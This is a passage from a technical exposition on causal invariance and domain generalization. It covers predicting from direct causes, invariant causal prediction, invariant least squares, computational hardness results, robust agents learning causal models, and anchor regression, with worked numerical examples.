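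$$P^e(Y\le y\mid X_{\text{pa}}=x)=P^e\big(g(x,N_Y)\le y\mid X_{\text{pa}}=x\big)=P^e\big(g(x,N_Y)\le y\big)=P\big(g(x,N_Y)\le y\big).$$

The first equality substitutes the label's equation, which has the same $g$ in every domain. The second drops the condition on $X_{\text{pa}}$ because the noise is independent of the direct causes. The third drops the index $e$ because the noise has the same distribution in every domain. The distribution of the label given its direct causes is therefore the same in every domain, however much the causes or the symptoms change. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and traces the result back to Haavelmo, but it is hard to know whether the conditions hold.

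They hold in a simpler version of the model with a cause, a label and a symptom:

$$X_1\leftarrow\text{noise of variance }1,\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N_2.$$

All noise terms are independent with mean zero, $N_Y$ has variance 1, and $N_2$ has variance $t$. Only $t$ differs between domains. Given $X_1=x$, the label has mean $x$ and variance 1 for every $t$, so the causal predictor, which outputs $X_1$, always has a mean squared error of 1.

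The best linear predictor that uses both features is

$$\frac{t\,X_1+X_2}{1+t}.$$

This formula combines the equations for $Y$ and $X_2$, so it is confluent in Haavelmo's sense, and it changes with $t$. A learner trained at $t=1$ gives each feature a weight of 1/2. At any $t$, its prediction is off by $(N_Y-N_2)/2$, which gives an error of $(1+t)/4$. This is half the causal predictor's error at $t=1$, equal to it at $t=3$, and 25 times as large at $t=99$, and it grows without limit as the symptom becomes noisier.

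### The worst-case theorem

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that a predictor built on invariant features is the best defence against an adversary who picks the test domain. Let $S$ be a set of features for which $P(Y\mid X_S)$ is invariant, such as the direct causes, and let $f_S(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain all distributions, subject to a technical condition, in which $Y$ has the same relation to $X_S$ as in training, whatever the other features do. Then, among continuous functions,

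$$f_S\in\arg\min_f\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

The proof constructs domains in which no rival predictor $f$ has lower risk than the conditional mean $f_S$. For any domain $Q$ in $\mathcal{P}$, let $Q'$ be a domain with the same joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$, but with the remaining features drawn independently of them, as if someone had shuffled the symptom column in the patient records. $Q'$ also belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, because $Y$ still has the same relation to $X_S$. In $Q'$, the remaining features contain no information about the label. Once their values are fixed, $f$ is a function of $X_S$ alone, and no such function has a lower squared error than $f_S$. So the risk of $f$ in $Q'$ is at least the risk of $f_S$ in $Q'$, which equals the risk of $f_S$ in $Q$. Since this holds for every $Q$, the worst-case risk of $f$ cannot be lower than that of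 $f_S$.

In the model at $t=1$, shuffling the symptom raises the error of the two-feature predictor from 0.5 to 2, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1. An intervention that generates $X_2$ at random, independently of $Y$, has the same effect. The result requires interventions on the features to be arbitrary because if $t$ can only vary between 0 and 3, the two-feature predictor is at least as good as the causal one in every domain.

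The causal predictor can also do better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider a model in which $X_2\leftarrow\gamma Y+N_2$ and the coefficient $\gamma$ takes a new random value in each domain. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, least squares on the pooled training domains has an average test error at least as large as the causal predictor's. If the mean is not zero, their proof requires $\gamma$ to vary enough. Suppose $N_2$ has variance 1 and the predictor trained at $\gamma=1$ again gives each feature a weight of 1/2. If $\gamma$ has mean 1 across test domains, this predictor's average error is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)$, so it beats the causal predictor on average when $\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)<1$. Real domains may well differ that little. On the School dataset, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' method did no better than pooling, and they suspect that the dataset's domains are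 too similar.

### Hidden confounding

The derivation requires the label's noise to be independent of its direct causes. A hidden confounder breaks this condition because it influences $X_1$ and is also part of the noise in $Y$. Suppose that $X_1$ and $N_Y$ still have variance 1 each, but a confounder gives them a covariance of 0.5 in the training domain. High values of $X_1$ then tend to occur with high noise, so the best linear prediction from $X_1$ alone is $1.5X_1$, with an error of 0.75. The error of this predictor rises to 1.25 in a domain where the confounder no longer affects $X_1$, and to 1.75 where the confounder's influence on $X_1$ has the opposite sign, even though the equation for $Y$ is the same in all three domains.

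With confounding, one has to distinguish the causal function, which is the part of the label's equation that depends on the features, from a regression of the label on its causes. Here the causal function is $X_1$, and its error is 1 in all three domains. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, explain when it remains the safest choice. For a label with equation $Y\leftarrow c(X)+N_Y$, they split the risk of any predictor $f$ into three terms:

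$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}^e\big[(c(X)-f(X))^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)+2\,\mathbb{E}^e\big[N_Y\,(c(X)-f(X))\big].$$

The first term is the error added by departing from the causal function $c$. The last term can be negative, in which case it is the reduction in error from using features that correlate with the label's noise. Effects of the label also correlate with that noise, so the formula also applies to the original model, which has no confounder. For the predictor $(X_1+X_2)/2$, the three terms are $(1+t)/4$, $1$ and $-1$. The reduction is the same in every domain, but the added error grows with $t$ and exceeds the reduction once $t$ passes 3.

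Suppose that in at least one possible test domain, an intervention makes the features independent of the hidden variables behind the noise. The last term is then zero in that domain, so every predictor has a risk of at least $\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)$. The causal function has exactly this risk in every domain, so it minimizes the worst-case risk even when the training domains have hidden confounders.

Ordinary regression does not find the causal function, because it returns $1.5X_1$ however much training data there is. One remedy is an instrument, a recorded variable that shifts $X_1$, affects $Y$ only through $X_1$ and is unrelated to the confounder. Even with an instrument, the training data may not determine which predictor the test domains require. Christiansen and colleagues construct a case in which the interventions make a feature a multiple of the hidden variable. The training data identify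 the causal function, but they fit many models that each require a different predictor in the test domains.

### Changes in the label's equation and unrecorded causes

A change in the function $g$, such as a different labelling rule at another hospital, invalidates the first equality in the derivation. Robert Lucas raised this objection in economics in 1976, when he argued that macroeconomic models had failed because new policies changed the equations used to predict their effects. Pearl replies that the user of a model should describe an intervention together with its side effects, including any on the equation of interest. That may work for a planner who knows the side effects, but a learner with no data from the test domain usually doesn't know them.

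Unrecorded causes of $Y$ can also make the prediction unstable, even if the underlying mechanism doesn't change. Suppose air pollution also raises $Y$, doesn't influence the recorded features and was constant throughout training. Its effect is then part of the noise in the learner's model. If pollution is higher in the test domain, the noise has a different distribution there, so the last equality fails.

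Haavelmo described this problem by distinguishing a factor's potential influence (how much the outcome would respond if the factor changed) from its factual influence (how much of the variation in a given dataset it accounts for). An omitted factor does little harm if its potential influence is small or if it hardly ever changes. In his experience, relations in economic data often looked simpler than theory suggested, so economists dropped factors that they would later have needed to explain a break in the data. A learner that selects features by their usefulness in the training domains can make the same mistake.

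The table compares the two predictors in the model under different changes between training and test. Both were fitted at $t=1$.

| Change in the test domain | Error of $X_1$ | Error of $(X_1+X_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Symptom noise rises to $t=9$ | 1 | 2.5 |
| Variance of the label's noise rises to 4 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Unrecorded cause raises every label by 3 | 10 | 2.75 |
| Effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ reverses sign | 5 | 1.5 |

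The two-feature predictor does better in the last three rows because the symptom responds to the actual value of the label, however that value came about, while $X_1$ is unaffected by the change. Relying on direct causes protects a predictor against changes in the other features but leaves it more vulnerable to changes in the label's own equation.

### Values outside the training range

Even when all three conditions hold, prediction can fail if the test domain contains values of $X_1$ that never occurred in training. The relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is the same in both domains, but the training data cover only part of it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the causal function could be any continuous function, then for any predictor and any chosen amount, there is a model that fits the training distribution exactly and makes the predictor's worst-case risk exceed the best possible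 by at least that amount.

A limit on the function's steepness makes an approximate guarantee possible. Suppose its slope never exceeds $K$, there is no hidden confounding, and test values lie at most a distance $\delta$ outside the training range. Two functions that agree on that range can differ by at most $2\delta K$ at a test value, so the excess risk is at most $4\delta^2K^2$. With $K=1$, this bound is 0.04 for $\delta=0.1$ but 16 for $\delta=2$, compared with a noise variance of 1.

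Linear functions don't have this problem, because their values on any interval determine them everywhere. The calculations with $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ rely on this property. Christiansen and colleagues' method uses an instrument and assumes that the function continues as a straight line beyond the training range, which cannot be confirmed from the training data.

Values that are rare in training can be a problem even when they fall within the training range. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a learner with limited data may select a simple function that fits well where training cases are common but badly where test cases are common.

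### Why stable features need not be causes

A predictor can be invariant without using causes. If domains differ only in $t$, always predicting the label's mean is also invariant, but its error is 2, twice that of the causal predictor.

Predicting the average label without using any features can still be sensible. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied data on 6,170 yeast genes, including experiments that each deleted one gene. A gene's activity can correlate strongly with a target gene's activity without influencing it. Deleting such a gene leaves the target unchanged, so a prediction based on the correlation fails, and the target's average activity predicts better. In 269 test problems of this kind, pooled regression on ten selected genes did poorly, while the average did comparatively well. Pooled regression worked well in 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target's activity.

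An effect of the label can also help predict it stably. If $t$ is 1 in every domain, the distribution of $Y$ given both $X_1$ and $X_2$ never changes, even if the variance of $X_1$ does. A predictor that uses both features then has an error of 0.5 in every domain, while one that uses only the direct cause $X_1$ has twice that error. The effect $X_2$ is stable only in combination with $X_1$, because the relation between $X_2$ alone and $Y$ still changes with the variance of $X_1$.

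The worst-case theorem applies to any invariant set, so here it covers both the causal predictor and the two-feature predictor. The causal predictor is optimal over a set of domains that includes those where the symptom changes, while the two-feature predictor is optimal over a set that excludes them. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proposes estimating the worst-case risk of each stable predictor and choosing the one with the lowest.

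Rojas-Carulla and colleagues separately assume that invariance holds in the test domain, an assumption they call strong and untestable on the training data. Their algorithm searches for feature sets that are invariant across the training domains and picks the one that predicts best. In simulations, it often included non-causal features whose equations had not changed between those domains. Invariant causal prediction is more cautious and keeps only the features that all invariant sets share.

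Some stable predictors contain no causes of the label. Horvath's epigenetic clock estimates a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. It has performed very well in many outside groups, though less well in some ethnic groups that were not in its training data. Age changes these marks, but Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* that the marks cannot cause chronological age, which is just elapsed time.

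### Predicting a cause from its effects

Machine learning often predicts a cause from its effects, as the epigenetic clock does. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that early work on causality and changing domains started from the idea that causal mechanisms should be invariant, but then found that many classifiers were solving such anti-causal problems. When every feature is an effect of the label, none is a direct cause, so a predictor restricted to direct causes would give the same answer for every case.

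Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digits as an example. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so the label causes the features. The mechanism is now $P(X\mid Y)$, the distribution of images for each digit. If it is independent of how often people write each digit, it can stay the same when those frequencies change. The relation needed for prediction does change, by Bayes' rule:

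$$P^e(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P^e(Y)}{P^e(X)}.$$

This is why the same finding can be a strong sign of pneumonia where the disease is common and a weak one where it is rare. A learner that knows the new label frequencies can put them into the formula. In domain generalization it doesn't know them, but if $P(X\mid Y)$ is invariant, a classifier's error rate on each class stays the same. Its overall error is an average of these rates, weighted by how common the classes are, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Take again the finding that appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia whenever the finding is present is wrong for 20% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, so its overall error is between 10% and 20% at any prevalence. This can still be worse than ignoring the finding. At a prevalence of 1.2%, the rule is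 wrong for about 10% of patients, while diagnosing no one with pneumonia is wrong for only 1.2%. The guarantee fails if $P(X\mid Y)$ changes, for example because a new scanner alters the images.

The direction of causation also affects whether unlabelled data can improve prediction. If the features cause the label, and the mechanism that produces the label is independent of the distribution of the features, then that distribution contains no information about how to predict the label. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that unlabelled cases cannot improve the estimate of $P(Y\mid X)$ in such causal problems but may do so in anti-causal ones, where the label causes the features. They report support for this prediction in a meta-analysis of results from three earlier studies.

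The causal direction between an input and its label can depend on how researchers define the label. If the label is whether a patient has pneumonia, an X-ray shows effects of the label. If the label is what a radiologist wrote after looking at the X-ray, the image is one of the label's causes. The equation for the label then differs between hospitals with different reporting habits.

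## Finding causes from differences between domains

The results on direct causes are useful only if we know which features are direct causes. A hospital that records forty measurements usually doesn't know this, and data from one domain are rarely enough to find out. Data from several domains can help, because the direct causes predict the label in the same way in every domain. If the relation between a set of features and the label changes from domain to domain, that set is not the full set of direct causes.

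### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into a statistical procedure. They assume that some set of features $S^*$ satisfies

$$Y^e=\mu+\sum_{j\in S^*}\gamma_j X_j^e+\varepsilon^e$$

in every domain $e$. The intercept, the coefficients and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the features in $S^*$. By the derivation in the previous section, the direct causes in a linear structural causal model form such a set if there is no hidden confounding and no intervention on the label. The user does not need to know which features the interventions acted on.

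The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, regress the label on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the residuals are the same in all domains.
2. Discard each subset that fails the test at a chosen significance level $\alpha$, say 5%.
3. Return the features that belong to every remaining subset.

A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data. It then compares the residuals in each domain with those in the other domains, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances.

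Take the simple model from the previous section, in which $Y\leftarrow X_1+N_Y$ and $X_2\leftarrow Y+N_2$, with $N_Y$ of variance 1. In one domain, $X_1$ and the symptom's noise $N_2$ both have variance 1. In the other, both have variance 4. With unlimited data, the four regressions give these results:

| Features used | Weights, domain 1 | Weights, domain 2 | Residual variance, domain 1 | Residual variance, domain 2 |
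|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 2/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 | 20/9 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4/5 and 1/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Only $\{X_1\}$ survives, so the procedure returns $X_1$, the direct cause.

With finite data the tests can make mistakes, but Peters and colleagues prove that the returned set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

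The procedure returns the intersection of all the sets that the test does not reject. If $S^*$ is one of those sets, the result contains only features in $S^*$. A valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so this holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$, so the procedure needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests, even though forty features have about a trillion subsets.

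### How much the domains must differ

The guarantee limits false discoveries, but the procedure can still miss causes. Suppose only the symptom's noise changes, from variance 1 to variance 4. The label then has variance 2 in both domains, so neither the empty set nor $\{X_1\}$ is rejected. No feature belongs to both sets, so the procedure returns nothing.

This caution is justified if all the noise is Gaussian, because a different model, in which $X_1$ is an effect of the label with equation $X_1\leftarrow Y/2+\text{noise of variance }1/2$, would produce exactly the same data in both domains. A change in the symptom can show that the symptom is not a direct cause, but it provides no evidence that $X_1$ is one. If the variance of $X_1$ changes instead, the empty set fails. That leaves $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$, so the procedure returns $X_1$.

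With only one domain, the procedure identifies no causes, apart from testing errors. With unlimited data, adding domains never shrinks the set of causes it identifies. Peters and colleagues give conditions under which it identifies every cause in linear Gaussian models. One sufficient condition is to have an undisturbed domain and, for each feature, a domain that intervenes on that feature alone. With 40 features, this could mean 41 domains. But two domains are enough if the second randomly rescales or shifts the noise of every feature at once. For some graphs, intervening on a single well-placed cause is enough.

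The interventions must also change the label's distribution. Peters and colleagues construct a label with two causes, $Y\leftarrow A+B+\text{noise}$, where $B\leftarrow -A+\text{noise}$. One domain has no intervention, in another $A$ is set to zero, and in a third $B$ is set to zero. If the noise in $B$ has the same distribution as $A$, the label's distribution is identical in all three domains, so the procedure returns no causes even though the interventions targeted both.

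Near-duplicate features cause a different problem. If a hospital records a patient's age twice and age is the only cause of the label, either column alone forms an invariant set. The two sets have no feature in common, so the procedure returns no features, even though it correctly rejected the empty set. Either column would have worked for prediction. In general, the intersection of invariant sets need not be invariant, so its features may not be enough for a stable predictor.

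### When the assumptions fail

An intervention on the label can lead to a false discovery. Suppose $X_1$ stays the same in the second domain, but the variance of the label's noise rises from 1 to 4 and the symptom's equation becomes $X_2\leftarrow 1.3Y+\text{noise of variance }1.3$. Regressing the label on the symptom alone gives a weight of 2/3 and a residual variance of 2/3 in both domains. Every other subset of variables fails the invariance test, so the procedure wrongly reports the symptom as a cause. This error occurs only because the two changes happen to offset each other. Peters and colleagues argue that when the domain directly influences the label, the procedure usually misses causes rather than reporting false ones.

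How patients are sorted into domains matters for the same reason. Researchers can split a dataset by anything that is not an effect of the label, such as a characteristic fixed before the disease began. But a specialist hospital that admits only severe cases selects its patients by the label, so the relation between the label and its causes will generally differ there.

A hidden confounder makes the ordinary test reject the true causes. In the confounded example from the previous section, $X_1$ and the label's noise each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5. If a second domain adds independent variation of variance 3 to $X_1$, the regression weight drops from 1.5 to 1.125, so the test rejects $\{X_1\}$. Peters and colleagues also propose a test for this situation, which searches for a weight $\gamma$ that gives $Y-\gamma X_1$ the same distribution in both domains. Here only the causal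 weight of 1 does. The guarantee still holds if the hidden variable has the same distribution in every domain, but regression no longer supplies the weights, so they are much harder to find.

Even without confounding, the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The search can stop early if the empty set survives or if the surviving sets share no feature, but it then finds no causes. To find any, the user generally has to test all subsets, limit their size, or first select a few promising features.

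### The most accurate invariant predictor

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, replaced the intersection with an optimization problem. They also weakened the assumption. The expected label given the direct causes must be the same linear function in every domain, but the variance of the noise may change. Their estimator minimizes

$$\sum_e\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq 0}\ \sum_e\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)\,X_j^e\big]\Big)^2.$$

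The left-hand sum is the ordinary squared error, and the right-hand sum penalizes correlation between the residuals and the features in use. Pooled least squares makes this correlation zero on average over the domains, while the penalty pushes it to zero in each domain. The penalty is zero exactly when, in every domain, $\beta$ is the best linear predictor based on the features it uses. With a large enough $\gamma$, the method therefore selects the most accurate of the predictors that are invariant in this sense.

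In the two domains where both variances rise from 1 to 4, pooled least squares gives $X_1$ a weight of 5/7 and the symptom a weight of 2/7. The fitted predictor has an average error of 0.71, compared with 1 for the predictor that outputs $X_1$. But its residuals correlate with the symptom, positively in one domain and negatively in the other. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 1.85, the predictor that outputs $X_1$ has the lowest objective value.

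For this to work in general, the domains must differ enough. A feature is spurious here if it correlates with the label's noise on average over the domains, as a symptom usually does. Fan and colleagues require that for every set containing a spurious feature, the best linear weights differ between at least two domains. Otherwise, linear information alone may not distinguish the direct causes from another set. In their example, $X_1$ and the label's noise both have variance 1/2, and the symptom is $X_2\leftarrow sY+\text{noise of variance }1$. If $s$ is 1/2 in one domain and 2 in the other, the best weight on the symptom alone is 0.4 in both. The average error of that predictor is 0.5, the same as that of predicting with $X_1$, so the objective cannot separate them.

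When the condition holds and $\gamma$ is large enough, the estimate approaches the true coefficients $\beta^*$ as the data grow. With $p$ features, $n$ examples in each of $E$ domains and well-behaved constants, the error satisfies, with high probability,

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{p}{nE}}+\frac{p}{n}.$$

Two domains can be enough. If there are not too many domains, the first term dominates, and it is the usual rate for linear regression on $nE$ examples without spurious features.

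The constants depend on how different the domains are. In the example with the coefficient $s$, the required $\gamma$ is roughly proportional to $\big((s_1+s_2)/(s_1-s_2)\big)^2$. This squared ratio is 9 if $s$ changes from 2 to 1, but 1,521 if it changes from 2 to 1.9. Since the bound on the error grows with $\gamma$, two nearly identical hospitals would have to supply far more patients to achieve the same bound.

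The two methods tend to make opposite mistakes, as the simple model shows. The table assumes unlimited data and a large $\gamma$.

| What changes between the domains | Invariant sets | Invariant causal prediction returns | Invariant least squares uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $X_1$ and noise of $X_2$ | $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| Noise of $X_2$ only | $\varnothing$, $\{X_1\}$ | nothing | $X_1$ |
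| Variance of $X_1$ only | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
| Nothing | all four | nothing | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |

Invariant causal prediction keeps only the features that appear in every invariant set. Invariant least squares keeps a feature if it improves accuracy and has shown no instability so far, so in the third row it chooses the predictor that also uses the symptom. A hospital that expects only its patient mix to change might reasonably prefer this predictor, but one about to replace its laboratory equipment probably should not.

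Fan and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with two domains and 12 features, of which three were direct causes of the label and three were spurious. Even with 1,000 examples per domain, invariant causal prediction failed to select the causes. The squared error of the coefficients stayed near 4 for pooled least squares regardless of the amount of data, but was about 0.1 for invariant least squares with 200 examples per domain. Fan and colleagues tuned the competing invariance methods using the true coefficients, which gave those methods an advantage. Invariant least squares can also drop causes if $\gamma$ is too large for the amount of data. With 300 examples, it retained all three causes for values of $\gamma$ between 15 and 3,000, but only one above about 4,000.

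### A computational barrier

Invariant least squares also has to search through the subsets of features to be sure of finding the minimum. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that no algorithm is likely to avoid exponential running time in every case. Even with only two domains and exact knowledge of all the variances and covariances, it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression weights in both domains. This means that an algorithm that solves the problem in polynomial time would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

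The proof translates 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a regression problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all $k$ conditions in a list, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Each condition allows seven of the eight possible combinations of its three variables. Gu and colleagues create a feature for each allowed combination, plus one extra feature, for $7k+1$ in total. In the first domain, the features are uncorrelated and every regression weight is 1. In the second, the weights are all 1 only for a set that contains the extra feature and one combination for each condition, with no contradictions between the combinations. Each invariant set therefore corresponds to exactly one solution of the puzzle, so finding out whether an invariant set exists also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

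If P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide the question in every case. Nor can such an algorithm always find a good approximation. For any fixed $\epsilon>0$, it fails to achieve a relative error of $d^{-\epsilon}$ on some problems with $d$ features. More data would not help, because the difficulty remains even when the covariances are known exactly. It also remains if there is only one invariant set, or if each feature correlates with only a few others. Ordinary regression with few relevant features is easier in this respect, because fast methods still achieve a reasonable prediction error.

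These are worst-case results, and the hard cases are artificial. Fan and colleagues report that an approximate search by gradient descent still worked in simulations with 70 features, though it is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

Gu and colleagues also propose an estimator that is efficient under an extra condition. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2E}\sum_e\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|.$$

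To find the penalty weight $w_k(j)$, one takes every set of at most $k$ features that includes feature $j$ and measures how much the best linear predictions from that set vary between domains. The weight is the smallest of these variations, so a feature that belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ features incurs no penalty. For 100 features and $k=2$, computing all the weights requires checking 5,050 sets, compared with about $10^{30}$ if sets of any size were included.

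With unlimited data and a large enough $\gamma$, the estimator finds the causal coefficients if the domains differ enough to meet Fan and colleagues' requirement and each direct cause belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ features. For $k=1$, the second condition holds if the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another. If two causes correlate differently in the two domains, neither predicts the label stably by itself, so $k$ must be at least 2. The second condition always holds once $k$ reaches the number of direct causes, but the search may then be as slow as before.

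A moderate $\gamma$ balances accuracy and stability. In the example where both variances rise from 1 to 4, increasing $\gamma$ gradually moves the weights from 5/7 and 2/7 to 1 and 0. Gu and colleagues tested the estimator by predicting the daily returns of two property companies' shares from the returns of other large companies on the same day and all returns on the day before. In the worst of four later periods, it explained 13% of the variance for one share and 5% for the other. The best competitor explained 5% for the first, and no competitor did better than predicting zero for the second. Since nobody knows the true causes of these returns, the result supports the estimator as a robust predictor but does not show that it found causes.

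### Whether good performance requires causal knowledge

Causal knowledge can help an agent perform well in new domains. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether it is necessary. They consider an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, whose value depends on the state of the world. The agent's regret in a domain is the expected value of the best policy for that domain minus the expected value of the agent's own policy. Low regret is a stricter requirement than low worst-case risk because the agent is compared with the best policy for each domain.

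The theorem uses a very large set of domains, one for every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where $f$ does not depend on any other variable. It might fix the value, add a constant to it or reverse a yes-or-no answer. A mixture might set a variable to 1 for a random 30% of cases and leave the rest unchanged. The interventions can act on any variable in the environment, including the label and variables that the agent never observes.

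Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not affect the environment and that the best policy differs between some domains. They prove that, for almost all such problems, the optimal policies for this set of domains determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the outcome's value. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ in every domain, its policies determine an approximate causal model that may miss weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out an optimal policy for each of these domains.

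A small example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose a doctor must decide whether patients have a disease, and each correct answer counts equally. An intervention sets a feature $X$ to 0 for everyone and gives the disease to a random share $p$ of patients. If the disease would otherwise have had probability $r$, its probability is now $p+(1-p)r$, and an optimal doctor switches from "healthy" to "sick" when this passes one half. If the switch occurs at $p=3/8$, then $r$ is 0.2. If the intervention instead sets $X$ to 1 and the switch occurs at $p=1/6$, then $r$ is 0.4. The feature therefore influences the disease, since changing $X$ from 0 to 1 doubles the disease's probability. If $X$ were only a symptom, both switches would occur at the same $p$. If the intervention only set $X$ and gave no one the disease, the doctor would say "healthy" in both cases, and the decisions would not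 reveal the difference.

The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that someone who could query its policy for every shift could reconstruct the model. The theorem does not imply that a neural network contains a causal graph in any readable form.

Richens and Everitt's theorem describes an agent that is told which shift has occurred and can change its policy accordingly. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the new patients, but knows about the treatment and can reason about its effects.

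Knowing the shift is not enough to guarantee good predictions if the training data don't determine the causal direction. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and $Y$ equals $X$ plus independent noise in the training domain. If an intervention sets $X$ to 3, the best prediction of $Y$ is 3 if $X$ causes $Y$, but 0 if $Y$ causes $X$, because the intervention then has no effect on $Y$. Both models can produce the same training data, so no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret from those data alone. Unlabelled data from the test domains could help, because an intervention on $Y$ changes the distribution of $X$ only if $Y$ causes $X$. Domain generalization doesn't allow such data, so a learner has to infer the direction from differences between the training domains or from further assumptions.

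Richens and Everitt point out that the task can only be harder for a learner that is not told the shift. Any agent with low regret in all domains could be told the shift and ignore it, so the theorem would apply to that agent as well. But a fixed predictor cannot achieve low regret over such a large set of domains, because the set includes pairs with identical features and opposite labels, such as one domain where nobody has the disease and one where everybody does. The predictor's regret is one half or more in at least one domain of each pair.

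The theorem therefore does not show that a predictor with a good worst-case risk must contain a full causal model. The theorem in the previous section shows that predicting with $X_1$ in the simple model gives the lowest worst-case risk when the symptom can change arbitrarily. But this predictor's regret is 0.5 when the symptom's noise has variance 1, and it approaches 1 as the symptom becomes more precise. Building this predictor requires knowing how the label depends on its direct causes, but not how the other features arise. Richens and Everitt expect that low regret over a smaller set of shifts would also require only part of the causal model.

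Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, later extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), coping with changes of domain requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than coping with changes of task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which domain they are in. Such an agent observes only its own history, so any information it has about the current domain must be in its memory. A fixed predictor has no such memory, so it cannot adjust to the domain in this way.

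## Limited shifts and partial causal knowledge

Predicting from direct causes alone protects against changes of any size in the other features, but it is less accurate when those features have not changed. In the simple model with a cause, a label and a symptom, its error is twice that of a predictor fitted to both the cause and the symptom, as long as the symptom is as noisy as in training. If we know roughly how large a shift can be, or which features it can affect, we can often keep some of the information that full invariance discards.

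### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a compromise between least squares and the causal coefficients. Their method needs a recorded variable $A$, the anchor, that nothing else in the system influences. It could be the hospital, the year or the laboratory batch. For a linear predictor with weights $b$, let $r_b=Y-b^\top X$ be the residual, with all variables centred at zero. Anchor regression minimizes

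$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_b-\mathbb{E}[r_b\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r_b\mid A])^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the hospital, $\mathbb{E}[r_b\mid A]$ is the average residual in each hospital. The left-hand term measures errors among patients of the same hospital, and the right-hand term measures how far predictions for whole hospitals are systematically too low or too high.

With $\gamma=1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. With $\gamma=0$, it ignores differences between hospital averages. As $\gamma$ grows, it pushes the average residual in every hospital towards zero and approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which estimates the causal effect if the anchor is a valid instrument.

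To compute the estimate, one multiplies each hospital's averages by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaves the patients' deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs least squares on the result. The learner therefore trains on data that exaggerate the differences between hospitals. Researchers have since applied the method to intensive-care data.

A slightly simplified version of an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows what $\gamma$ does. Let $A$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let

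$$X\leftarrow A+H+N_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow X+H+N_Y,$$

where $H$ is a hidden confounder and $H$, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1. A predictor that outputs $bX$ has the residual

$$Y-bX=(1-b)A+(1-b)N_X+(2-b)H+N_Y.$$

The anchor accounts for the part $(1-b)A$, so anchor regression minimizes

$$(2-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+\gamma(1-b)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{3+\gamma}{2+\gamma}.$$

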